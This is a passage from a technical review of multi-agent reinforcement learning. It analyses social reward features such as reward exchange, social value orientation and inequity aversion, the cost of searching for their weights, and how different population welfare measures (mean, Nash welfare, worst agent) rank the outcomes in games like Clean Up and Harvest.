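The feature formulas explain much of this. With one food source, an agent that ate last earns 0.33 per step by standing at the food without eating. Hunger reduces its reward by only 0.33 × 0.15, or about 0.05 per step, so it has a strong incentive to wait until its partner arrives and eats. The partner is then the last eater and has the same incentive. The designers had in effect written turn-taking into the features, and the search set how strongly to reward it.

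With two food sources the internal weight is 0, so an agent can eat repeatedly without penalty while it is alone. It gives way only when both agents go for the same food. Neither gets anything when both try to eat, so giving way also prevents a deadlock. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better coordination rather than from one agent giving up food for the other.

### Testing the claims

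Sequeira and colleagues wrote that with two food sources the best weights gave more attention to the reward from eating, and that agents learned to disregard each other's needs when food was plentiful. Their table shows the opposite weighting, with 0.20 on fitness, less than with one source, and 0.80 on the external feature. The agents may still have behaved as described, because the external feature is 0 unless they meet at the same food, and even a large weight has little effect if they seldom meet there. The gain was only 2.5 per cent, and the table gives no measure of how much the runs varied.

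They also concluded that the social features raised total fitness with little effect on individual fitness, but they tabulated only totals. They noted that one agent typically starved under the fitness-only reward. If that agent ate almost nothing in the version with one food source, its fitness was near −15,000 and its partner's was near 11,000. If the two agents shared the tuned total equally, each would get about 1,180, so the partner would lose nearly 10,000 and the starving agent would gain about 16,000. The conclusion could still hold for an agent that does not know which of the two it will be, since mean fitness per agent rises from about −2,015 to 1,178.

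That defence doesn't work when agent 1 is always the stronger. An equal share of 8,019.2 is about 4,010. Agent 1 did better than this under the fitness-only reward if agent 2's fitness was below about −3,570. A loss of that size is less than a quarter of the loss from never eating. Without separate figures for the two agents, nobody can tell whether the tuned weights helped agent 1 or deprived it of a large part of its food.

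The experiment also had no agents with weights tuned for individual fitness. Fitness-only agents cannot replace them, because a single agent can gain from weights on other features, as in Hawk–Dove and the search for worms. A designer could find individually tuned weights by searching for each agent's weights in turn until neither agent's weights changed.

Testing the comparison with a stable population of siblings would require a run with one tuned agent and one fitness-only agent, and Sequeira and colleagues reported only matched pairs. Their totals do show what such a run would have to find. With one food source, a rare fitness-only newcomer that met its own kind half the time, as full siblings do, would do better than the tuned agents if

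½ × (its fitness beside a tuned partner) + ½ × (−2,015) > 1,178

so it would need a fitness of about 4,370 beside a tuned partner. The winner in the fitness-only runs may have reached 11,000 against a partner that was competing for every meal. The tuned weights could therefore easily be open to invasion even among siblings.

### Social features based on other agents' rewards

The 2011 features describe particular acts around food, so they cannot be used in a game without food. Later researchers mostly used features based on the agents' rewards, which exist in every game. But agents rarely earn rewards at the same step, so earning more at one step, for example by eating an apple, does not make an agent meaningfully richer than the others.

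Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a fading total of each agent's rewards:

eⱼ(t) = d·eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at step t, and d is a number a little below 1. With d = 0.95, an apple adds 1 to the total when the agent eats it and still counts for about 0.6 ten steps later. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used this total to write three common social features in the same notation.

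The simplest is the others' average outcome. Agent i's reward becomes

rᵢ + α·ē₋ᵢ

where ē₋ᵢ is the mean of the other agents' fading totals and α is the weight.

A closely related method, reward exchange, works with each step's rewards directly. Every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i learns from

s·rᵢ + (1 − s)·r̄₋ᵢ

where r̄₋ᵢ is the others' mean reward at that step. Dividing by s gives the agent's own reward plus λ times the sum of the others' rewards, with λ = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). This is the same λ as in the effort game. At s = 1/n it equals 1, and every agent learns from the same common reward.

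Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents with five values of λ in nine games. The table gives the mean collective returns for three of the games. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or work together to mine gold, which gives a higher reward.

| Game | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
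| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |

In the effort game the population did best at λ = 1, but in Clean Up the common reward produced little more than half the return that λ = 0.5 did. Guo and colleagues suggested that agents learn too little about their own actions under a common reward, the same objection Hughes and colleagues had raised to group rewards. The best weight for a population of learners can therefore be lower than the best weight in theory. The Clean Up results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 340 at λ = 0.5 and 410 at λ = 0.75, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

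### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. It expresses the balance as an angle φ. In the version used by Mohamed and colleagues, the social term is

α(cos φ · eᵢ + sin φ · ē₋ᵢ)

At 0° the term contains only the agent's own outcome, at 90° it contains only the average of the other agents' outcomes, and at 45° it weights the two equally.

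Guo and colleagues used the angle as a target instead. They calculated the actual angle between an agent's reward and the others' average, arctan(r̄₋ᵢ/rᵢ), and subtracted w times its distance from the target from the agent's reward. If an agent gets 4 and the others average 1, the angle is about 14°, which is 31° short of a 45° target. If everyone gets 1, or everyone gets 10, the angle is 45° and there is no penalty. The penalty depends only on how the rewards are divided, so an agent prefers everyone getting 10 to everyone getting 1 only because its own reward is still in the formula.

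A high target angle can also make agents too generous. In the Harvest games, Guo and colleagues found that some agents deliberately left apples for others, so more apples stayed on the map and the group's return fell. Even so, average returns in all nine games were highest at 90°, after the researchers chose w for that angle.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues adapted a third feature, inequity aversion, from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It has separate penalties for being behind and being ahead:

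−α · (average of max(0, eⱼ − eᵢ)) − β · (average of max(0, eᵢ − eⱼ))

Both averages run over the other agents j. Suppose agent i has a fading total of 6 and the other two agents have 10 and 3. Agent i is 4 behind one and 3 ahead of the other, so the penalty is 2α + 1.5β. The two averages are social reward features with weights −α and −β.

The penalty for being ahead gives an agent a reason to leave the apples and help clean the river in Clean Up, while the penalty for being behind gives it a reason to fine whoever is ahead, which can protect the apples in Harvest if it deters overeating. But when Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest, the agents almost stopped harvesting or spent their time fining each other, so their collective return ended at −1,935.

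The same researchers found a different failure in Clean Up, where agents with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating. An agent that has just eaten appears to be ahead of one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner will soon have apples of its own. If no agent has any apples, none is ahead or behind, so inequity aversion gives them no reason to start eating again.

### A preference over future returns

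Wei and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing what agents will earn. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper with a 2022 conference date that went online in 2026, combined concern for others and concern for equality in one formula. For two agents it is

u = (α·Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − α)·Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the agents' returns from the current step onwards. The number α, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ, at most 1, controls how much inequality matters. The formula fails for negative returns, so the calculation handles gains and losses separately and subtracts one result from the other.

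At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, the lower return counts for more, until only the lower one counts. The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but the formula gives indifference at ρ = 1, and near ρ = 0 it approaches a weighted geometric mean, which already favours equal returns. With α = 0.5, two agents with returns of 5 each give u = 5 whatever ρ is. If one has 9 and the other 1, the result depends on ρ:

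| ρ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | very large and negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u for returns of 9 and 1 | 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1 |

After each training episode, the algorithm calculates both agents' returns from every step, combines them into u, and updates the policy using u in place of the agent's own return. If one agent cleans the river and the other eats more apples 50 steps later, those apples count towards the value of cleaning. A fading total would include them only after the partner had eaten them.

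Wei and colleagues chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 for Clean Up after testing a range of values. They then trained pairs of agents ten times in a harder version of the game, in which cleaning failed half the time. These pairs earned 0.31 points per step. Pairs rewarded with their mean reward earned 0.18, inequity-averse pairs 0.14 and selfish pairs 0.12. Both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning in nine of the ten runs, compared with two for inequity aversion and none for the other methods.

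Rewarding both agents with their mean reward is equivalent to setting α = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The tuned agents differ from that baseline in both parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered. In separate sweeps, lowering α made the agents clean more, although very low values made their rewards much less equal. Lowering ρ hardly changed total cleaning but divided it more evenly. The extra apples therefore probably come more from concern for the partner than from concern for equality.

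The evidence from Harvest is weaker. With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, a pair earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the mean reward, but Wei and colleagues trained every method with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. In further trials with five agents, only the extreme setting ρ = −10 improved the result, and the group still overharvested.

### What an agent needs to observe

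Each feature requires information that may not exist outside a simulation.

| Social feature | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| Internal feature (2011) | Whether it ate last, and whether food is present |
| External feature (2011) | The same, and whether the other agent is present and trying to eat |
| Others' average, reward exchange and social value orientation | The others' mean reward |
| Inequity aversion | Every other agent's reward separately |
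| Altruism-and-fairness preference | Every agent's rewards up to the end of the episode |

The mean of the other agents' rewards is not enough to compute inequity aversion. If an agent has a reward of 5 and two others have 0 and 10, its reward equals their average, but it is behind one and ahead of the other.

An agent needs these numbers only during training; afterwards, its policy acts on its ordinary observations. Two robots from the same laboratory could therefore share reward records while they train, but competing companies would probably refuse to. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that estimated other agents' rewards from their observed behaviour.

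More information can also make learning harder. Wei and colleagues pointed out that if another agent's rewards barely depend on the learner's actions, including them only adds noise. In a group of 50 agents spread over a large map, a feature that covers only the nearest few may work better than one that covers everybody.

### Feature scale and relative weights

A feature's influence depends on its weight, its size and how often it is nonzero. In the version of Harvest that Hughes and colleagues used, eating an apple earns 1 point and being fined loses 50. If each of five agents gives the others' mean reward a weight of 0.2, an agent's reward rises by 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 when another agent eats an apple and falls by 0.2 × 50/4 = 2.5 when another agent is fined. The agents therefore have a strong reason to stop fining each other but hardly any reason to leave apples for their neighbours.

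Fading totals change the scale again, because each reward counts at many later steps. One apple adds 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d) to the running social term, or 20 when d = 0.95. Lowering d to 0.9 reduces the sum to 10, so the social feature loses half its influence even though its weight is the same. Units also affect the scale. The penalty for missing a target angle is 57 times larger if the program measures the angle in degrees instead of radians.

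A common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Mohamed and colleagues did this in the methods that changed the policy update directly, so that the same range of weights would make sense in games with very different rewards. However, a weight on a standardised score is not comparable with a weight on raw reward, so a designer who reports weights should also report how the program scaled the features.

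Only the ratio between the weights affects the best policy, as with the agent looking for worms. If policy A earns a return of 12 and policy B earns 10, doubling the weights gives 24 and 20, and A is still better. The weights [0.14, 0.57, 0.29] from the foraging game are in the ratio 1:4:2, apart from rounding, so [1, 4, 2] defines the same best policy. The other two results have the ratios 1:1:1 and 1:4:0. These simple ratios suggest that the search tried only a few values for each weight.

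A search can therefore drop one dimension. If the fitness feature certainly needs a positive weight, the designer can fix that weight at 1 and vary only the others, over a range wide enough to include their best values. For the agent looking for worms, the best weight on neglected actions was 6.7 times the weight on eating, so a search from 0 to 1 would have missed it. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only weight vectors of length 1. They sampled these more densely where results looked promising and tested all-zero weights separately. With two features, a single angle specifies the vector, as in social value orientation.

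Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the agent's behaviour can't change how long the episode lasts. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) similarly shows that adding a constant to a social dilemma's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the share of their rewards that players can keep and still cooperate.

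These results concern the best policy, which a learner may not find. In the experiment with the food boxes, the best fitness-based reward gave 0.7 for a meal and −0.005 for each hungry step. The small penalty encouraged exploration because the agent's initial estimates were close to zero, which made untried actions look slightly better than tried ones. Many newer algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for varied behaviour. If a designer doubles all the weights but leaves that bonus unchanged, the agent will explore less.

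A designer can check for such effects by adding a feature that involves only the agent itself. Mohamed and colleagues included agents whose extra term was their own fading total. On one measure of group welfare in Harvest, this control scored higher than every agent with a social feature. Without this control, they might have credited concern for others with a gain that came from rescaling the agent's own reward.

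### The cost of a grid search

A grid search tries every combination of a few levels for each weight. With p features, one weight fixed at 1, and L levels for each of the other weights, there are L^(p−1) combinations. Each combination needs several training runs with different random seeds.

The table shows the compute needed for Clean Up with three runs per candidate and 5 million steps per run. The times are based on speeds that Guo and colleagues measured with agents acting at random. The older simulator ran about 2,700 steps per second in a single copy, and their own ran 610,000 steps per second across 4,096 parallel copies on a graphics processor.

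| Features | Levels | Candidates | Training runs | Older simulator, one copy | Parallel simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 39 hours | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 5 | 625 | 1,875 | 40 days | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 10 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.8 years | 2.8 days |

These figures cover only the simulation, and learning takes additional time. Guo and colleagues estimated that complete training in Clean Up was 50 to 140 times faster with their software. Faster simulators have made grids of three or four features practical, but each extra feature still multiplies the compute required by the number of levels. Searching over separate weights for each agent would take far more compute, since five agents with three features and five levels each would need 5¹⁰ candidates, or almost 10 million.

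Testing fewer levels of a shared weight saves time but can hide a sharp change in returns. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, searched over a single shared weight s, the proportion of its own reward that each agent keeps. In one of their games with seven agents, the mean collective return was 295 when agents kept 33 per cent and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. A search that went straight from 46 to 33 per cent and stopped there would have made reward exchange look rather weak.

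In Guo and colleagues' target-angle results for open Harvest, the collective return fell from 80 at 0° to 69 at 22.5° and 68 at 45°, then rose to 238 at 67.5°. A designer who tried only the first three angles would also have been misled, concluding that the feature did harm.

Willis and colleagues tried nine levels with five random seeds, training for 18 million steps per seed at each level, or 810 million steps per game excluding the preliminary training. The agents first learned to act selfishly, then continued training from one level to the next as the share they retained fell. This tests whether a weight can move a group out of selfish habits, which is a stricter requirement than learning to cooperate from scratch. The result at one level may therefore depend on what the agents learned at earlier levels.

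It can be better to choose the least sharing that gives nearly the full benefit than the candidate with the highest mean, because small random differences among the best candidates then do not decide the weights. Willis and colleagues used a statistical test to rule out levels that were clearly worse than the best, then picked the largest retained share among the rest. Guo and colleagues chose the smallest λ that achieved at least 95 per cent of the best return, which was 0.25 in Coop Mining, 0.5 in Clean Up and 1 in open Harvest.

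Searching a large grid also inflates the winner's score. In Clean Up with five agents, Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 candidates with three runs each. If all 108 were equally good and their results followed a normal distribution, the best three-run average would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. With the standard deviation of 340 that Guo and colleagues found at λ = 0.5, the overestimate would be about 500 points. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the risk by subtracting one standard deviation from each candidate's mean before ranking them, which penalised weights that worked well in only one run. They then retrained the selected agents from scratch with eight new random seeds and reported only those results.

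## Deciding what counts as the population's fitness

Most of the searches described so far ranked their candidates by the agents' total or mean fitness. The total is easy to compute, but a designer who defines the population fitness W differently can arrive at the opposite weights from the same training runs.

### Five ways to score a population

For n agents with fitnesses f₁, …, fₙ and mean m, researchers mostly use one of these:

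- the mean, m = (f₁ + … + fₙ)/n, or the sum, which is n times as large
- the fitness of the best agent, max(f₁, …, fₙ)
- the fitness of the worst agent, min(f₁, …, fₙ)
- the negative standard deviation, −√(((f₁ − m)² + … + (fₙ − m)²)/n), which is 0 when all agents do equally well and falls as they drift apart
- Nash welfare, the geometric mean (f₁ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a search ends with five candidate settings for a group of four agents, and the agents eat the following numbers of meals a day under each one. Bold marks the best score in each column.

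| Setting | Meals per agent | Mean | Best agent | Worst agent | Negative standard deviation | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 0 | **9** | 12 | 0 | −5.2 | 0 |
| B | 20, 2, 2, 2 | 6.5 | **20** | 2 | −7.8 | 3.6 |
| C | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 6 | **5** | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **0** | 3 |
| E | 10, 10, 8, 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | −2.4 | **7.5** |

Each setting ranks first on one measure. Setting A has the highest mean, although one agent starves. Agents eat the most equal amounts in setting D, but every agent there eats less than every agent in C or E. Only the negative standard deviation can rank a population first when all its members would be better off in another.

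The sum and the mean rank settings in the same order while the number of agents stays fixed, but they can rank them differently if agents reproduce or die. For example, ten agents with 5 meals each have a higher sum than setting A (50 versus 36) but a lower mean (5 versus 9).

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) joins three of the measures in one formula for comparing reinforcement learning policies:

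W = ((f₁ᵖ + … + fₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Wei and colleagues used this form inside each agent's reward, whereas here it is used to evaluate the outcome after learning. It gives the mean at p = 1 and Nash welfare at p = 0, and it approaches the worst agent's fitness as p falls towards minus infinity. In the example, as p falls, setting E overtakes A before p reaches 0.5, where E scores 7.8 and A scores 6.75. Setting C does not overtake E until p is between −4 and −5. A designer with a moderate dislike of inequality would therefore choose E without settling on an exact p.

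Raising p above 1 moves the score towards the best agent. Economists usually rule this out because of the Pigou–Dalton principle, which *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes as requiring welfare to rise when resources pass from a better-off individual to a worse-off one. In setting B, moving one meal from the agent with 20 to an agent with 2 lowers the best-agent score to 19. The mean is a borderline case because the same transfer leaves it unchanged.

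Doubling one agent's fitness multiplies Nash welfare by the same factor whether that agent started with 1 meal or 100. This helps when the agents' fitnesses are not in comparable units. Suppose two agents divide ten apples, and an apple adds 2 to agent 1's fitness but 1 to agent 2's. The sum is highest when agent 1 gets all ten, and the worst-agent score is highest when agent 1 gets a third of them. Nash welfare is highest when each gets five, and this would still be true if an apple added 50 to agent 1's fitness.

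### A hundred agents competing for food

Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *The Influence of Social Display in Competitive Multiagent Learning*, scored the same populations by the mean, the best agent and the negative standard deviation. Each population had 100 agents with shared weights. At every step, each agent either tried to eat or did nothing. There was food for a fixed share of the population, and if more agents than that tried to eat, none of them ate. An agent was almost hungry after missing one meal and hungry after missing two. When n agents ate, each gained 1/n in fitness, and each hungry agent lost 1/100 per step.

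The agents could also meet in random pairs. The social feature was +1 if the other agent was not hungry, −1 if it was, and 0 if there was no meeting. Its weight ranged from 0 to 0.8, and the rest of the weight went to the agent's own change in fitness.

This fitness formula makes the choice of measure unusually important. If the two halves of the population eat on alternate steps, no agent goes hungry and each gains 0.01 per step on average. If one agent eats at every step while the other 99 go hungry, that agent gains 1 per step and the mean gain is 0.0001. Alternating is therefore 100 times better when measured by the mean gain but 100 times worse when measured by the best agent's gain.

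When half the population could eat at once, mean fitness and the best agent's fitness both rose with the social weight and with the chance of meeting. The population with a social weight of 0.8 and agents that met at every step scored highest on both measures. Evenness fell instead, and was highest in populations whose agents cared only about their own fitness or never met. An outer loop that selected by the mean would therefore have chosen the largest social weight available, while one that selected by evenness would have chosen 0.

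The selfish agents all learned similar habits, trying to eat with a probability of about 0.4 to 0.6 when they were not hungry and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were. They often got in each other's way. In the social populations, the agents' habits diverged even though they all had the same weights, which improved coordination but also led to large differences in fitness.

Sequeira and colleagues called the winners "high-status" individuals. These agents ate often, and the others learned to value seeing them well fed. The sizes of the two rewards help explain this. With a social weight of 0.8 and 50 agents eating, a meal adds 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.004 to an agent's reward, whereas meeting a well-fed companion adds 0.8. The learning rule made an agent more likely to repeat its last action, in proportion to the reward that followed. An agent that did nothing and then met a well-fed companion became more likely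 to do nothing again, and one that ate before such a meeting became more likely to eat. Small early differences could probably grow into fixed roles this way. An agent could even earn a high reward all its life while it went hungry and its fitness fell.

In populations where agents met half the time, a social weight of 0.8 raised the mean only when about half the agents could eat at once. With less food, coordination was too hard for the agents, and with more, even selfish agents got enough. The best agent gained at every level of food, most of all when food was scarce. A designer who looked only at the best agent would have concluded that the social feature worked best when food was scarce, even though it did nothing for the average agent then.

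### Productive groups with destitute members

Mohamed and colleagues found the same conflict in Clean Up with modern learning algorithms. They wanted agents to have social features without seeing each other's rewards. Each agent trained a network to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then ran the other agents' observations and actions through the same network to estimate what it would have earned in their place. If an agent only cleaned, its network would soon stop predicting the reward for an apple accurately, so each agent also stored up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and kept training the network on them.

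Some versions added a look-ahead, the future return the agent would expect in the other's position, so that a cleaner waiting for its apples no longer looked poor.

For each method, the researchers picked one setting by collective return and one by Nash welfare, then tested these settings on fresh seeds. The table gives the test results for groups of five, using the settings picked by collective return.

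| What the agents learned from | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Others' average, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The group that gathered 1,530 apples had split into eaters and cleaners. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. The split formed early in training and lasted until the end.

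Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards gathered about 12 per cent fewer apples but shared them almost equally. They shared the cleaning a little less evenly, with the two lowest earners doing 51 per cent of it, where an equal split would be 40. The loss of production is less certain than the gain in equality, because the 95 per cent intervals for collective return overlap (1,530 ± 289 and 1,353 ± 93), while those for Nash welfare are far apart (70 ± 34 and 270 ± 19).

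The estimates alone did not make the division more even. In the third row of the table, the agents used their estimates to adjust how strongly they learned from each action. When the researchers instead added the same estimates to the reward, the group gathered 1,512 apples and the poorest agent again got nothing.

A strict geometric mean would be 0 for any group in which one member got nothing. To avoid this, Mohamed and colleagues added 1 to every return before taking the mean and subtracted 1 from the result. Their formula would give about 116 if four agents had shared 1,530 apples equally and the fifth had none, and about 41 if three had shared them equally and two had none. The actual score of 70 suggests that a second agent often got very little.

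Adding 1 is harmless when returns are in the hundreds, but it can change the ranking when returns are small. In the example with four agents, it raises setting A from 0 to 5.8, above setting C at 5.5, even though one of A's agents starves.

Across the settings that the researchers tried in Clean Up with five agents, Nash welfare and collective return rose together until collective return reached about 1,000 apples. Above that, agents shared the apples well in some settings, but in others some agents got few. A designer whose group is still failing to clean the river can therefore use either measure.

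Choosing the setting with the highest Nash welfare on a few seeds does not guarantee a fair group on other seeds. With the setting that scored best on Nash welfare in tuning, agents with a social value orientation and true rewards gathered 1,710 apples in the tests, but their Nash welfare was 61 and the poorest agent got nothing.

With seven agents, three of the measures each put a different group first:

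| What the agents learned from | Returns from richest to poorest | Collective return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' average, true rewards | 568, 555, 545, 541, 401, 0, 0 | 2,609 | 80 |
| Others' average, estimated rewards | 426, 409, 383, 352, 285, 64, 34 | 1,953 | 199 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 178, 166, 162, 155, 150, 142, 116 | 1,069 | 151 |

The first group scores highest on the sum, the second on Nash welfare and the third on the worst agent. Equality also reduced the total much more than it did in the smaller group, with the third group gathering 59 per cent less than the first.

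### High Nash welfare without concern for others

In Harvest, raising the group's total reward left most agents worse off. Seven agents that learned only from their own points collected 211 in total, about 30 each. When Mohamed and colleagues added the others' average reward to each agent's own, the total roughly tripled to 657, but one agent took about 560 of it. The other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what the selfish agents collected, and Nash welfare fell from 30 to 6.

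Nash welfare was misleading in a different way. The control agents, rewarded only for their own outcomes, came first in Harvest on this measure, with a score of 42. Their poorest member also did better than the poorest in any other group, with 31 points, and their total of 302 points was higher than that of the plain selfish agents. This was a good outcome, but a high Nash welfare is therefore not evidence that agents have learned to care about each other.

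Selecting by Nash welfare in Harvest also tended to undo the effect of the social features. For agents with a social value orientation and estimated rewards, the setting with the highest collective return gave 280 points and a Nash welfare of 19. The setting with the highest Nash welfare gave 214 points and a Nash welfare of 30, almost exactly the same as selfish agents.

Fines cause another problem, because they can make returns negative and a geometric mean needs positive numbers. The researchers counted every negative return in Harvest as 0, so an agent that lost 5 points and one that lost 5,000 had the same effect on the score. One method averaged a collective return of −1,604 but still had an average Nash welfare of 15, half that of the selfish agents. The average return varied enormously between seeds, so a few disastrous runs probably caused most of the loss, and the size of their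 losses barely affected Nash welfare.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini welfare function, which works with negative returns. The function sorts the agents from worst to best, multiplies each agent's fitness by a weight that is larger for worse-off agents, and adds the results. In the four-agent example, weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 give setting E a score of 6.4 and setting A a score of 6.0. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst-off agent gives that agent's fitness.

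### Turn-taking and the order of averaging

Sometimes somebody has to take a loss, and the only fair arrangement is to take turns. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room. At each step, an agent stays where it is, pulls a lever and loses 1 point, or goes to the door. With five agents, the door opens if at least three pull at the same step, and each agent at the door then earns 10 points. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door.

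In groups that reached this total, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. The researchers then gave each agent a record of everyone's past returns and reduced the agent's reward for its gains if it had been ahead of the others. With these inequity-averse agents, the total dropped to 13.1, but the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.3. Most of the drop came from poor coordination. Each agent independently pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three pulled it only 18 per cent of the time.

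Whether a score reflects turn-taking depends on when the designer averages returns over episodes. At least one agent loses a point in every successful episode of Escape Room, so the worst agent's return within such an episode is at most −1 whether or not the agents take turns. If the designer first averages each agent's returns over many episodes and then takes the minimum, turn-taking counts as fair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues for averaging first. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* says averaging first suits a policy that will run many times, while scoring each run separately suits one where a single run matters. Averaging can hide harms that later runs can't undo, such as an agent starving.

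In a symmetric game with shared weights, every agent has the same expected fitness. Even if agents split into eaters and cleaners in every run, averaging each agent's returns over enough runs makes them look equal, and the mean, best-agent, worst-agent and Nash scores would all be identical. To avoid this, Mohamed and colleagues calculated each score within a run, then averaged the scores across runs.

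Because the lever makes some returns negative, they added 5 to every return in Escape Room, on top of the usual 1, before computing Nash welfare. The size of this shift determines how much inequality lowers Nash welfare. The table compares fixed roles, with returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1, to an equal division of the 13.1 points that agents with a ledger earned.

| Shift | Nash welfare with fixed roles | Nash welfare with equal shares |
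|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 53.1 | 52.6 |

With a shift of 1, equal shares score more than twice as high as fixed roles, but with a shift of 50, fixed roles score higher. A Nash welfare score therefore needs to be reported with its shift.

### Why the rate of cooperation is a poor substitute

More cooperation does not always raise the population's fitness, although many studies of social dilemmas report how often agents cooperate and treat a higher rate as a better result. In the effort game, two agents with λ = 2 each learn an effort of 1.5, three times that of selfish agents, but each ends up with a fitness of 3 − 1.5² = 0.75, the same as selfish agents. In Clean Up, five agents that never stop cleaning have the highest possible rate of cooperation but collect no apples.

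Getting others to cooperate can also cost more than the cooperation is worth. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, analysed a population in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. An institution spends θ on each cooperator, and the cooperator's payoff rises by aθ, where a measures how efficient the payment is. Social welfare is the agents' total payoff minus the institution's spending. With i cooperators it comes to

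i × (b − c − (1 − a)θ)

With b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8 in a population of 100, cooperation becomes advantageous once θ passes about 1.28. At that point each cooperator adds 0.74 to welfare, but this falls to 0.4 at θ = 3 and to zero at θ = 5. The long-run rate of cooperation keeps rising with θ, so a designer who maximised that rate would always have a reason to raise θ further.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the payment that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the break-even point, and that it moves closer as selection gets stronger. A designer who insists on a rate of cooperation that requires a larger payment reduces the population's welfare, but the two goals are compatible if the required payment is near the best one. Their calculation adds up welfare only while the population is still a mixture of cooperators and defectors, so it gives little information about the payoffs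 after everyone has settled on one behaviour.

The cheapest way to reach a cooperation target can involve spending too little to maximise social welfare. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), 10,000 agents on a grid played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours, and an institution paid cooperators who had few cooperating neighbours. Among the payments that brought cooperation above 90 per cent, about 2.6 per cooperator cost the institution least in total, while about 3.0 produced the highest welfare.

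Agents can enforce cooperation themselves. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) let some cooperators give up part of their payoff to punish defectors, and others to reward cooperators. Punishment raised the rate of cooperation most, but reward raised welfare more. A reward increases the total payoff if the recipient gains more than the giver loses, whereas a punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished and transfers nothing to anyone.

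In Harvest, each fine from the beam must save 51 apples to make up for what the agent that fires and the agent it hits lose together. The inequity-averse agents that ended with a collective return of −1,935 must have hit other agents at least 38 times per episode on average.

In some games, the rate of cooperation is a reasonable guide to welfare. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026), cooperation moves a group into a more valuable game and defection moves it into a less valuable one. Cooperation and welfare rose and fell together. Han, Song and colleagues reviewed a wide range of mechanisms in *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2026) and traced the mismatch between cooperation and welfare to hidden costs borne by individuals or institutions. They recommended making welfare the main objective.

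With reward weights, a bonus for a neighbour's success does not itself lower anyone's fitness, because it enters only the agent's reward. The remaining losses come from what the agents do, such as cleaning when they could be eating, or firing beams, and collective return already includes them. But social welfare in this research is still a total, so it is no better than collective return at detecting an agent that gets nothing.

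### What each measure leaves out

Summing the agents' fitness suits a designer who owns all the agents and can redistribute what they produce. If five robots put their apples in one basket, it doesn't matter which robot picked them. The sum also works with negative fitness and gives the same ranking whether the designer averages over episodes before or after scoring. But it allows any loss to one agent as long as the others gain more in total.

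Scoring a population by its best agent makes sense when the designer will keep only one, for example after training ten controllers to find a good one. This score ignores losses to the other agents, and it is sensitive to luck, because the best of 100 agents will usually have had better luck than most.

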